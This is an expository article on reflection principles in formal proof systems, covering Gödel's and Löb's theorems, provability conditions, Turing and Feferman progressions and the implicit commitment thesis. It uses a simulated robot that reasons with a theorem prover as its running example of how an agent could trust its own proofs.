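# Reflection principles for formal proof systems and reasoning about an agent's beliefs

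## Formal provers, quoted sentences and beliefs as theorems

A reflection principle is a statement, inside a logic, that whatever a given proof system proves is true. Its simplest form is "if φ is provable, then φ", where φ stands for any sentence. Logicians and set theorists have long studied such principles, which also arise in theorem provers, programs that build or check formal proofs. Some artificial intelligence researchers use them to reason about an agent's beliefs. If an agent believes a sentence only when it has a proof of it, a reflection principle for its proof system lets an observer infer φ from "the agent believes φ" without repeating the agent's reasoning.

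Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Such a system therefore cannot prove the full reflection principle for itself. If it could, it would be able to prove its consistency in one line, because a proof of 0 = 1 would imply that 0 = 1, which is false. So anyone who trusts such a prover relies on an assumption that its axioms do not prove.

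### Systems, proofs and truth

A formal system has a language, which determines which strings of symbols count as sentences, as well as axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and a theorem is the last sentence of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule, so checking a proof takes no insight.

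A small example of a formal proof system, E, has only sentences of the forms even(n) and ¬even(n), where n is 0, 1, 2, ... and ¬ means "not". Its axioms are even(0) and ¬even(1). Its only rule is that even(n + 2) follows from even(n), and ¬even(n + 2) from ¬even(n). The sequence even(0), even(2), even(4) is therefore a proof of even(4), and someone who didn't know what "even" means could check it.

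A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. E is consistent because its rule always adds two, so it proves even(n) only for n = 0, 2, 4 and so on, and ¬even(n) only for n = 1, 3, 5 and so on. A system is sound if all its theorems are true in the intended interpretation, which for E is the ordinary meaning of "even". If the axioms were ¬even(0) and even(1) instead, the system would still be consistent, but all its theorems would be false. It would become sound again if "even" were interpreted as "odd". Soundness, unlike consistency, therefore depends on what the symbols are taken to mean. A sound system is always consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but the system with swapped axioms shows that a consistent system need not be sound.

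The standard system is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has axioms for the successor function (the next number), addition and multiplication, and an induction scheme, by which any formula φ holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. The theorems of Gödel that matter here also hold for some weaker systems, but not all. For example, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, and Gödel's results do not apply to it.

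### Quotation and the provability predicate

E has sentences about numbers but none about sentences. To state anything about proofs inside a logic, one needs quotation, a term ⌜φ⌝ that names the sentence φ, just as "Paris" in quotation marks names the five-letter word rather than the city. In a formal system, the name can be a code number (a Gödel number) or a syntax tree, a data structure that records how the sentence is put together. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) allow either in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*.

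Suppose we give even(n) the code 2n and ¬even(n) the code 2n + 1, so that even(4) has code 8 and ¬even(3) has code 7. The codes of E's theorems are then exactly the numbers that leave remainder 0 or 3 on division by 4. The claim "E proves even(4)" becomes the claim that 8 is one of these numbers, which PA can prove. E cannot state this claim because its language has no way to express remainders. Gödel discovered that systems with enough arithmetic can describe their own proofs in this way.

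Let F be such a system. The philosopher Peter Smith's lecture notes, Smith (2009), in *Back to Basics*, define a relation Prf(m, n), which holds when m is the code of a proof in F and n is the code of the sentence proved. To decide whether it holds, a computer confirms that m codes a sequence of formulas, that each line is an axiom or follows by a rule, and that the last line has code n. All of this needs only loops whose length one can bound in advance. F can replicate the computation: it has a formula, also written Prf, that it proves for each pair of numbers in the relation and refutes for each pair outside it. The provability predicate puts an existential quantifier in front:

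Prov(x) means: there is a p such that Prf(p, x).

Checking a candidate proof takes a bounded number of steps, but because of the quantifier, finding out whether any proof exists requires a search that may never end. A program can list the theorems of F one after another, but for systems of this strength, no program can decide for every sentence whether it will appear on the list.

Three claims about a sentence φ now need separate notation, because much of the confusion in this subject comes from sliding between them.

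| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F ⊢ φ | There is a proof of φ in F. |
| F ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) | There is a proof in F of the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in F". |
| φ is true | φ holds in the intended interpretation, whatever F proves. |

A formal system can prove false sentences, as the swapped version of E does, and it can fail to prove true ones. Gödel constructed a sentence G that F proves equivalent to ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). If F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to its own unprovability, G is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, someone outside the system can see the truth of a sentence that the system does not prove.

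### The provability conditions and Gödel's second theorem

Some formulas that pick out the theorems of F lack the properties needed for proofs about provability. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays listed a complicated set of requirements in 1939, and Martin Löb replaced it in the 1950s with the version now standard. The arrow → means "if … then".

- **If F ⊢ φ, then F ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝).** When φ has a proof in F, F also proves that it has one. The reason is that F can check the proof.
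- **F ⊢ Prov(⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜ψ⌝)).** F proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the rule that takes φ and "if φ then ψ" to ψ.
- **F ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜φ⌝)⌝).** F proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. This is the opening condition again, now as a theorem of F where before it was a fact about F.

None of these justifies the step from Prov(⌜φ⌝) to φ. That step is called reflection, and by Löb's theorem F can prove the implication Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ only if F proves φ.

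F refutes 0 = 1, so it is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. The sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), written Con(F), therefore expresses that F is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, then F does not prove Con(F).

The theorem concerns only derivability in F. A different system may still prove Con(F), and mathematicians may have excellent grounds for accepting it. A proof of Con(F) inside F would not have reassured anyone, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one asserting its own consistency, as the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observe. The real loss is to Hilbert's hope of securing strong theories by proving their consistency in a much weaker one. If a theory cannot prove its own consistency, a weaker part of it cannot prove it either.

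The theorem also depends on how one writes the provability predicate. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant under which φ counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code proves ¬φ. If F is consistent, exactly the same sentences satisfy the variant and Prov, but F can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. F has a proof of ¬(0 = 1) with some code k, so a proof of 0 = 1 with a code above k would not count. F can also prove, by checking the finitely many cases, that no proof of 0 = 1 has a code up to k. This is no evidence that F is consistent, because the definition simply excludes any proof of 0 = 1 with a code above k. An engineer who gives a machine a formula for "what I can prove" therefore has to check how the formula is defined, and not only which sentences satisfy it.

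The second incompleteness theorem gives an example of the remaining case, a system that proves "φ is provable" when φ is not provable. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA gives a system T that is also consistent. T proves that 0 = 1 is provable in PA, and therefore in T, since T contains PA. But because T is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1.

### From theorems to beliefs

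In "Logicians who reason about themselves" (1986), Raymond Smullyan proposed reading results like these as results about believers. Ahrenbach (2024) quotes his claim of a "complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and systems that prove them. The translation replaces "F proves φ" with "the agent believes φ". The provability conditions then describe an introspective agent. If it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. It knows that it draws conclusions by modus ponens and that it is introspective in this way. The sentence G becomes "the agent does not believe this sentence". Gödel's second theorem becomes the claim that a consistent agent of this kind cannot believe that its beliefs are consistent. An agent that reasoned in T would believe that it believed 0 = 1, without believing 0 = 1.

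If the agent believes every theorem of F, it is logically omniscient. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, calls it absurd that someone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them. Kurt Konolige's "deduction model" avoids this by giving an agent an initial set of beliefs in some internal language and a deduction process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. The theorist can therefore take limited resources into account. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, called it "a natural model of belief for robot agents". Kaplan and Schubert (2000) later treated belief as the output of any finite computation that meets certain constraints, an approach that leads to what are now called belief machines.

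As a working definition, an agent believes φ when its prover has accepted φ. Every belief is then a theorem of F, so whatever holds of all theorems of F holds of all the agent's beliefs. The reverse does not follow, because there are many theorems the agent has never proved. Prov(⌜φ⌝) expresses only that a proof exists, not that anyone has found it.

Even so, this is a limited notion of belief. Anything the agent perceives, through a camera for example, has to be added as an axiom, and is only as reliable as the camera. The model doesn't allow for errors in reasoning. Nor can the agent retract a belief, because once φ has a proof, no later axiom removes it. There are no degrees of confidence either, so an unproved sentence that is 99 per cent likely has the same standing as a wild guess. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares conceded much of this in a paper announced in *New report* (2015) by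 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended the model as the best then available for abstract reasoning about other reasoners. That defence seems fair, because questions about the model have exact answers, and it reveals some obstacles that would be hard to see in a messier model.

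### A simulated robot and its observer

Later in 2015, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reported that Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar planned to build toy models of agents inside a theorem prover. The running example here is a toy of that general sort. A simulated robot moves on a table, one square at a time. It has a proof checker and a formal system F, which includes arithmetic and some axioms describing the table. Another part of its program, which may be very unreliable, proposes proofs. The robot accepts a sentence only when the checker accepts a proof of it. An observer knows the robot's program and reasons in a logic of her own. She has three questions about the sentence φ, "the robot never leaves the table while following its present plan".

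If the robot has stored a proof of φ, she can confirm that it believes φ by running the checker on the proof herself. If it has not, she can say that the robot does not believe φ yet, but she has no general method for establishing that it never will. She may also be able to prove in her own logic that a proof of φ in F exists, without having the proof itself. This shows that the robot could come to believe φ, provided that her own logic is not mistaken about provability in the way T is.

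A proof of φ in F establishes that φ is true only if F is trustworthy about φ, which the observer has to assume. Suppose the axioms describe a table five squares wide, but the simulator uses one that is four squares wide. The robot drives off the edge even though the axioms are consistent, the proof is valid, and the checker works correctly.

She can sometimes get by with less than full soundness. If she writes the simulator into φ as an explicit computation, φ becomes a purely arithmetical claim about every time step. If φ were false, the robot would leave the table at some particular step, and F could prove this by carrying out the computation up to that step. F would then prove both φ and its negation, so the consistency of F is enough for a safety claim of this form. Consistency is not enough for "the robot eventually reaches the charger", because a consistent system can prove that a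 step with a certain property exists when none does, just as T proves that there is a proof of 0 = 1.

**Can the robot hold the same trust in itself, or in a successor?** Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine M that reasons in a system S and builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. Even if M knows that the assistant reasons correctly within S, it cannot infer φ from "the assistant has proved φ", because that would require it to affirm that what S proves is true. Weaver notes that the same obstacle keeps M from trusting itself. The observer of the robot on the table can assume that F is sound because she reasons outside F, but the robot would have to derive F's soundness from F's own axioms.

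Related problems arise in practice. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* uses "reflection" in the programmer's sense, meaning a system's ability to inspect and modify itself, and proposes that every such modification should come with a proof. A robot that rewrote itself under that rule would need some reason to rely on the proofs its new version later accepted.

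## Reflection schemas and the limit set by Löb's theorem

The robot's observer has to write down her assumption that F is sound before she can use it in a proof. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so she cannot write "every theorem of F is true" as a single arithmetical sentence. She can instead write an infinite family of sentences, one for each φ, without referring to truth in any of them.

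### The schemas and the rule

From here on, □φ abbreviates Prov(⌜φ⌝), "φ is provable in F". The local reflection schema for F consists of all sentences of the form

□φ → φ,

where φ is any sentence in the language of F. The uniform reflection schema consists of all sentences of the form

for every n, □φ(ṅ) → φ(n),

where φ(n) is any formula about a number n. The dot means that the numeral for n goes inside the quotation marks, so □φ(ṅ) is the claim that F proves φ(0) if n is 0, φ(1) if n is 1, and so on.

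Each instance of the local schema is also an instance of the uniform schema, with a φ that does not depend on n. The uniform schema is properly stronger, as Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*. For example, let φ(n) be "at some step after step n, the robot visits the charger", and suppose the observer has shown that for every n, F proves φ(n). With the local schema, she can derive φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and as many more as she likes. But her proofs are finite, and no finite number of these conclusions amounts to "the robot keeps returning to the charger for ever". She can derive that conclusion directly from one instance of the uniform schema.

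If φ is 0 = 1, the local instance becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since F refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(F). Any other sentence that F refutes would work as well. Consistency is therefore a single instance of the local schema, but, as Łełyk and Nicolai also note, it is equivalent to reflection for all sentences stating that every number passes some mechanical test. "The robot never leaves the table" was a sentence of this kind, which is why consistency was enough for it. "The robot keeps returning to the charger" is not, because no bounded computation can show that the robot will fail to return.

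There is also a reflection rule, which allows φ to be inferred once F has proved □φ. It resembles the local schema but is much weaker, because it does not apply when □φ is only an assumption in an argument. If F is sound, the rule adds no theorems, because whenever F proves that φ has a proof, φ does have one. If F is unsound, the rule can make it inconsistent. For example, the system T of the previous section, PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), proves that 0 = 1 is provable in T, so the rule would allow it to infer 0 = 1.

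Two unrelated principles are also called reflection principles. In set theory, a reflection principle is the claim that whatever is true of the universe of all sets is true of some set within it. In the theory of rational belief, Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle requires you to believe something to degree r on the supposition that your future self will believe it to degree r. This principle concerns trust in your later beliefs, but it uses probabilities, not proofs, so none of the theorems below apply to it as they stand.

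### One proof at a time

Suppose the robot considers the sentence "if p is the code of a proof of φ, then φ", or Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝) → φ, for a specific number p. PA proves every sentence of this kind. *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (Nogina, 2014) gives the short argument, which also works for F. If the proof checker accepts p, then F proves φ, and therefore proves the implication. If the checker rejects p, then F proves that p is not the code of a proof of φ, and the implication follows from that. The argument works even when φ is 0 = 1.

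These results do not give F a proof of □φ → φ, even though F proves the implication for p = 0, p = 1, p = 2 and so on, and every proof has some code p. F proves each case differently, depending on what the checker does with that particular p, and a proof in F is finite, so it cannot go through all of them. An argument about an unspecified p would have to get from "p is a proof of φ" to φ without any p to examine, which is the step reflection was supposed to provide.

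F can even prove that it proves every case. In *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories*, Łełyk and Nicolai derive this in a weak fragment of arithmetic, following the two cases above. But F lacks the step from "for every p, F proves the case for p" to "for every p, the case for p holds".

Weaver shows that no consistent system of this strength can always take that step. Let A(g) be "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that for every g, S proves A(g). Either g is not such a proof, and a computation confirms it, or g is such a proof, and then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). If S could infer "for every g, A(g)" from this, it would prove its own consistency. Logicians call this inference Kleene's rule. Adding it to F, for premises that F itself proves, has the same effect as adding the uniform schema.

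Nogina also worked out what lies in strength between reflection for a single proof and the full local schema. One such principle, for a specific candidate u, is "if PA proves that u is a proof of φ, then φ". If u is a proof of φ, PA proves this implication. If it is not, PA proves that it is not, and PA could also prove that u is a proof of φ only if PA were inconsistent. So the principle requires exactly the assumption Con(PA). Adding a layer gives "if PA proves that PA proves that u is a proof of φ, then φ", which requires the stronger assumption that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. Each further layer requires a still stronger assumption, and the local schema is stronger than all of them.

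A robot that has a proof in its memory can therefore run the checker without using a reflection principle. It needs the principle when it has established that a proof exists but does not have the proof itself.

### Löb's theorem

In the early 1950s Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. The reasoning that shows Gödel's sentence G to be true but unprovable does not settle this. Löb answered the question in 1955 by proving the more general result that if F proves □φ → φ, then F proves φ. Since F proves □H → H by the construction of H, it also proves H.

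The proof uses another self-referential sentence. For any φ, Gödel's method yields a sentence L such that F proves L ↔ (□L → φ). L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Suppose that F proves □φ → φ.

| Line | F proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | F proves line 1, and whatever F proves, it also proves to be provable |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Line 2, since provability is closed under modus ponens |
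| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Line 3, by modus ponens inside the box again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | If a sentence is provable, it is provable that it is provable |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The supposition |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 and the construction of L |
| 10 | □L | F proves line 9, so it proves that L is provable |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ. They show that if L is provable, so is φ, because F could combine □L → φ with □L. The supposition is not used until line 7, where it lets F infer φ from "φ is provable", which gives line 8. Line 8 is the conditional that L is equivalent to, so F proves L. F therefore proves □L as well, and φ follows from line 8.

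The table's entries do not depend on whether φ is true or whether F is sound. F proves the reflection instance for 2 + 2 = 4 only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4, so the instance adds nothing useful. If F does not prove a sentence, it does not prove that sentence's reflection instance either. If F is sound, every instance of the schema is still true, including the informative ones, none of which F proves.

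Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. If F proved Con(F), it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and so, by Löb's theorem, 0 = 1. A consistent F therefore does not prove Con(F). Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's, and Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) remark in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that it is little more than Gödel's theorem for a slightly different system. Suppose F proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to F as an axiom. The new system proves ¬□φ, which says that F does not prove φ. But if F does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to F causes no contradiction, so the new system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the new system is inconsistent, so F proves φ.

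### A robot that asserts its own reliability

Let φ again be "the robot never leaves the table while following its present plan", and suppose that the plan takes the robot over the edge at step twelve. An engineer wants the robot to rely on its own past and future proofs, so he builds a system F* that contains F and, for every sentence ψ, the axiom "if F* proves ψ, then ψ". He can write these axioms because Gödel's method allows axioms to refer to the system they belong to. He may also think they add no risk, since each only expresses the confidence he already had in the robot's proofs.

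F* satisfies the provability conditions, so the eleven-line derivation in the table works in F* for every sentence. F* therefore proves that the plan is safe (φ), and also that 0 = 1. The robot's checker accepts the proof of φ because every step is valid, and the robot drives off the tabletop. The robot's hardware and checker worked correctly, and its axioms about the tabletop may all have been true.

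Löb's theorem also applies to belief. Suppose a reasoner believes "if I believed that my plan was safe, it would be safe". If the reasoner satisfies the provability conditions and can form the sentence L about its own beliefs, it will come to believe that the plan is safe. Smullyan called a reasoner modest if it believes such a conditional only when it already believes the conclusion. Similar arguments produce contradictions in some logics of knowledge and belief.

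The engineer can leave the axioms out, but then the robot may be unable to act in cases where it intuitively should be able to. Weaver describes a machine that must prove a sentence A₀ before it may act. It finds a short proof that A₀ is provable, but the proof of A₀ itself is astronomically long. As a simple repair, he considers letting the machine act on a proof of □A₀ whenever it may act on a proof of A₀. This is the reflection rule applied to actions, and it is harmless if F is sound. However, it does not help if the machine proves "A₀ or □A₀" without proving either half. Con(F) is an example: F proves "Con(F) or □Con(F)", because if F is inconsistent it proves everything, but a sound F proves neither Con(F) nor □Con(F). The machine can argue informally that A₀ holds either way, but it cannot turn that argument into a proof. The repair also does not help when the machine has proved "for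 every n, □A₀(ṅ)" and needs "for every n, A₀(n)".

### Reflection for a weaker system

The observer can adopt a system F₁ that consists of F and the uniform schema for F. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, as the table shows. If □ means "provable in F" and the proof is carried out in F₁, every step through line 9 is valid, so F₁ proves L. Line 10, the claim that F proves L, does not follow, because the proof of L uses line 7, an axiom that F lacks. F₁ proves reflection for F, but has the same difficulty with reflection for F₁ that F had with reflection for F.

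A stronger system can often prove reflection for a weaker one without a special axiom. Set theory, for instance, can define truth for sentences of arithmetic. It can then prove that the axioms of PA are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, and so, by induction on the length of proofs, that every theorem of PA is true. PA cannot formalize this argument about itself because, by Tarski's theorem, no formula in its language defines arithmetical truth.

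Such a proof is only as trustworthy as the stronger system. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) gives the example of Zermelo set theory. ZFC, the standard set theory, proves it consistent, but ZFC also contains the axiom of replacement. Someone less sure of replacement than of Zermelo's axioms gains no certainty from the proof. Fallenstein and Kumar's construction in the theorem prover HOL4 likewise requires an assumption about a stronger system for each use of reflection.

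Adding reflection can also make a consistent system inconsistent. For example, adding T's own local schema to T would make 0 = 1 provable. T is contrived, but Łełyk and Nicolai mention a more natural example, a theory of truth called FS, after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard. All of FS's arithmetical theorems are true, yet adding its uniform schema makes it inconsistent. Anyone who adds a reflection schema therefore has to judge that the system is sound, not just consistent.

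### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

If the observer has accepted F₁, she can add reflection for F₁ to get F₂, then reflection for F₂, and so on. Alan Turing studied how far one could take this in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). In the simplest version, each stage adds the consistency of the stage before:

- T₀ is PA.
- Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ with the axiom Con(Tₙ).
- T_ω contains the axioms of all the finite stages, and T_ω₊₁ adds Con(T_ω).

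The subscripts are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, ω², ω^ω and beyond. Feferman (1962), in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, extended the study to progressions that add a reflection schema at every stage instead of a consistency statement.

The definition above stops determining a unique theory at T_ω₊₁, as Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*. The sentence Con(T_ω) has to contain a finite description of the infinitely many axioms of T_ω, in effect a program that lists them. Different programs can list the same axioms, and PA cannot always prove that they do. Each stage therefore depends on the notation chosen for its ordinal, which is a number that codes a program for building up the ordinal from smaller ones. The standard collection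 of notations is Kleene's O.

Turing proved that for every true sentence of the form "every number passes this test", there is a notation for ω + 1 at which the progression proves it. Fermat's last theorem is such a sentence, where a number passes if it does not code a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* proves Turing's result using a program e that is meant to list the stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, whose limit is ω. Before e lists n, it tests all numbers up to n. If they all pass, it lists n. If one fails, it lists the stage directly after the limit of its own list.

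Fermat's theorem is true, so no number fails the test, and e is a correct notation for ω. The limit stage is T_e. The following argument can be formalized in PA. If some number failed the test, T_e would contain the next stage, which has Con(T_e) as an axiom. T_e would then prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's second theorem, be inconsistent. Hence if T_e is consistent, Fermat's theorem is true. Since the stage after T_e has Con(T_e) as an axiom, it proves Fermat's theorem.

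The infinitely many consistency statements in T_e play no part in this argument, although it appears to prove any such truth by affirming consistency alone. The encyclopedia gives a misleading description of PA that would do just as well: "the usual axioms, and also 0 = 1 if Fermat's theorem has a counterexample". Since there is no counterexample, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. The consistency of PA under that description immediately implies Fermat's theorem, but nobody who doubted the theorem would have any reason to accept that PA, so described, is consistent. Similarly, one needs to know that Fermat's theorem is true to know that e is a notation for ω. Turing was aware of this, and Walsh quotes his verdict: "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value."

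Turing hoped that local reflection would prove more than consistency, and conjectured that iterating it would eventually prove every arithmetical truth. Feferman refuted the conjecture. According to Frittaion's *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024), iterating either consistency or local reflection over PA yields exactly what follows from PA together with all true sentences of the form "every number passes this test". We call this collection PA⁺.

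Local reflection never gets beyond PA⁺, because if a stage is within PA⁺, then PA⁺ also proves each new axiom "if this stage proves φ, then φ". If the stage proves φ, then so does PA⁺, and the axiom follows. If it does not, then "no number codes a proof of φ at this stage" is a true sentence of the kind PA⁺ contains, and the axiom again follows. This resembles Nogina's argument for single proofs, with PA⁺ as the checker. PA⁺ doesn't prove every true sentence of the form "for every n there is an m such that ...", so no stage of local reflection proves them all either.

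Feferman proved that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage of a progression that adds the uniform schema. His proof uses a result by Joseph Shoenfield about the ω-rule, which lets one conclude "for every n, φ(n)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Shoenfield showed that PA becomes complete if it may use this rule whenever a computer program can generate the proofs of the premises. Uniform reflection has a similar effect with finite proofs. If one stage proves φ(n) for each n, and a later stage proves that it does, the uniform schema gives "for every n, φ(n)".

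Feferman's original proof is very intricate. Pakhomov and colleagues give a shorter one, which also makes it easier to see what the theorem is worth. It has three steps:

1. For any sentence φ of arithmetic, construct a computable ordering of numbers that is a well-ordering exactly when φ is true. A well-ordering is one without infinite descending sequences, and only along such an ordering does it make sense to iterate reflection.
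2. Show that iterating uniform reflection along this ordering, and then once more, proves the principle of induction along the ordering.
3. Derive φ from that principle.

They also determined how many stages a proof needs. Sentences become harder as their quantifiers alternate more often between "for every" and "there is". A true sentence with 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for every", has a proof along some ordering of length ωⁿ + 1. For three blocks, ω + 1 is enough. The bound is sharp, because some true sentence with 2n blocks has no proof along any ordering of length ωⁿ or less that PA can verify to be computable and linear.

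The first step of the shorter proof is a problem for someone who wants to learn whether φ is true. Before she can trust the stages built along the ordering, she has to know that it is a well-ordering, and the statement that it is one is equivalent to φ. A mistake here can be serious, because some numbers look like notations but are not, and the corresponding theories may be inconsistent. The encyclopedia gives the example of a program whose list begins with the stage after its own limit, which yields a theory that proves its own consistency.

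No single notation chosen in advance works for every arithmetical truth. A computable notation gives a theory whose axioms a program can list, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to it. Feferman showed that uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth along some endless sequences of notations, called complete paths. But Walsh reports that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic.

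Franzén (2004), in *Transfinite Progressions*, contrasts this line of work with a second one, due to Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev, which starts from a fixed and well-behaved ordering. The number of steps then measures a theory's strength. Walsh gives the example of repeatedly adding consistency statements to a weak arithmetic. It takes ε₀ steps to match PA on sentences of the form "every number passes this test", where ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and twice that to match PA with Con(PA). This works only for natural notations, and nobody has a precise definition of "natural". Pakhomov and colleagues quote Franzén's comment that Feferman's theorem is "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic", meaning that the outcome depends on how one describes a set of axioms, not only on which axioms it contains.

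### Does accepting a theory commit one to its reflection schema?

Even the step from T₀ to T₁ needs some justification. Łełyk and Nicolai quote Feferman's view that the axioms added by a reflection principle "express a certain trust" in the earlier system. The philosopher Walter Dean named the underlying idea the implicit commitment thesis. It holds that anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is thereby committed to further statements in its language that the axioms do not prove. The usual example is the theory's consistency, since it seems odd to say "I accept PA, but I have no view on whether it is consistent".

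An obvious argument for the thesis appeals to truth. If you accept the axioms, you think they are true, and since the rules preserve truth, you should think all the theorems are true too. Brauer objects that this argument depends on a theory of truth and fails on some attractive ones. He also objects that where the argument works, the reflection schema follows from the axioms together with the theory of truth, so the commitment was already explicit.

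Brauer's own argument uses certainty instead. In his sense, you are mathematically certain of a claim when you have no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose you are certain of some axioms, under a description that you understand, but have grounds to doubt "if φ is provable from these axioms, then φ". You must then find it plausible that φ is provable but false. In that case one of the axioms would also be false, and you had no grounds to doubt those. So you are in a position to be certain of every instance of the local schema. The same argument then applies to the theory you get by adding these instances to the axioms. One odd consequence is that nobody can be mathematically certain that a list of axioms captures everything that is mathematically certain, because the list's consistency would also be certain but would not follow from the list.

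I find this hard to fault when the axioms are as simple as those of Robinson arithmetic, a small fragment of PA that Brauer uses as his example.

It does not carry over to theories that one merely has good reasons to believe, as Brauer concedes. Gottlob Frege seems to have had good reasons to believe the axioms in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902. If this weaker justification always passed from axioms to theorems, Frege would also have been justified in believing 0 = 1, which nobody is. Brauer also stays neutral on the uniform schema, which seems to require the further knowledge that every number has a numeral.

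Łełyk and Nicolai do argue for the uniform schema, and derive it from two principles that look much weaker:

- **Invariance.** If a simple procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof in a second theory, and a weak arithmetic can verify this, then anyone who accepts the second theory has all the commitments of the first.
- **Axiomatic reflection.** If a weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then anyone who accepts the theory is committed to "for every n, φ(n)".

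Neither axiomatic reflection nor invariance alone requires commitments beyond what PA proves, but together they yield the uniform schema. For each specific p and n, PA proves the implication "if p is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". These implications can be the axioms of a new theory. By axiomatic reflection, anyone who accepts the new theory is committed to the implication for all p and n, which is uniform reflection for φ. By invariance, anyone who accepts PA has this commitment too.

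The derivation is correct, but it probably would not persuade someone who rejects the uniform schema. Invariance allows one to relabel theorems as axioms, and axiomatic reflection then allows one to generalise over them, so together they have the same effect as Kleene's rule, at least for the cases that matter here. Axiomatic reflection also carries a stronger commitment than it seems to. Łełyk and Nicolai discuss a version of PA with the extra axioms "no number up to n codes a contradiction in second-order arithmetic", for each n. If second-order arithmetic is consistent, PA already proves each of these by computation, so they add no theorems. But by axiomatic reflection, anyone who accepts PA in this form is committed to the consistency of second-order arithmetic, a far stronger theory. As with Turing's notations, the result depends heavily on how the axioms are described.

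Dean himself rejects the thesis. He argues that some positions in the philosophy of mathematics are epistemically stable: they give a coherent reason to accept a theory and no reason to accept anything beyond it. His examples are William Tait's account of finitism, on which primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA, captures all reasoning that doesn't presuppose infinite totalities, and Daniel Isaacson's thesis that PA captures exactly the truths one can perceive from an understanding of the natural numbers. Dean also notes that uniform reflection over a weak arithmetic is equivalent to the full induction scheme of PA. On the implicit commitment thesis, someone who accepts the weak theory because she doubts full induction would already be committed to full induction. Colclough (2024) also treats the thesis and epistemic stability as incompatible.

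Brauer replies that Tait's finitist can accept each proof in primitive recursive arithmetic but cannot describe the theory as a whole, because she cannot grasp the general notion of a primitive recursive function. She therefore never accepts the theory under a description, which Brauer's version of the thesis requires. He concedes that Isaacson's view does undermine the thesis in full generality, and defends a slightly weaker version. Łełyk and Nicolai concede less. They hold that nobody can accept PA without a general notion of what its axioms are, and that this notion is enough to bring in the uniform schema, so no theory is epistemically stable in Dean's sense.

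Others take intermediate positions. Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh hold that someone justified in believing a theory is entitled to its uniform schema, meaning that they may by default believe the schema without an argument for it. Nicolai and Piazza, in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, propose that accepting a theory brings a fixed set of additional principles, and argue that this is compatible with both finitism and Isaacson's thesis.

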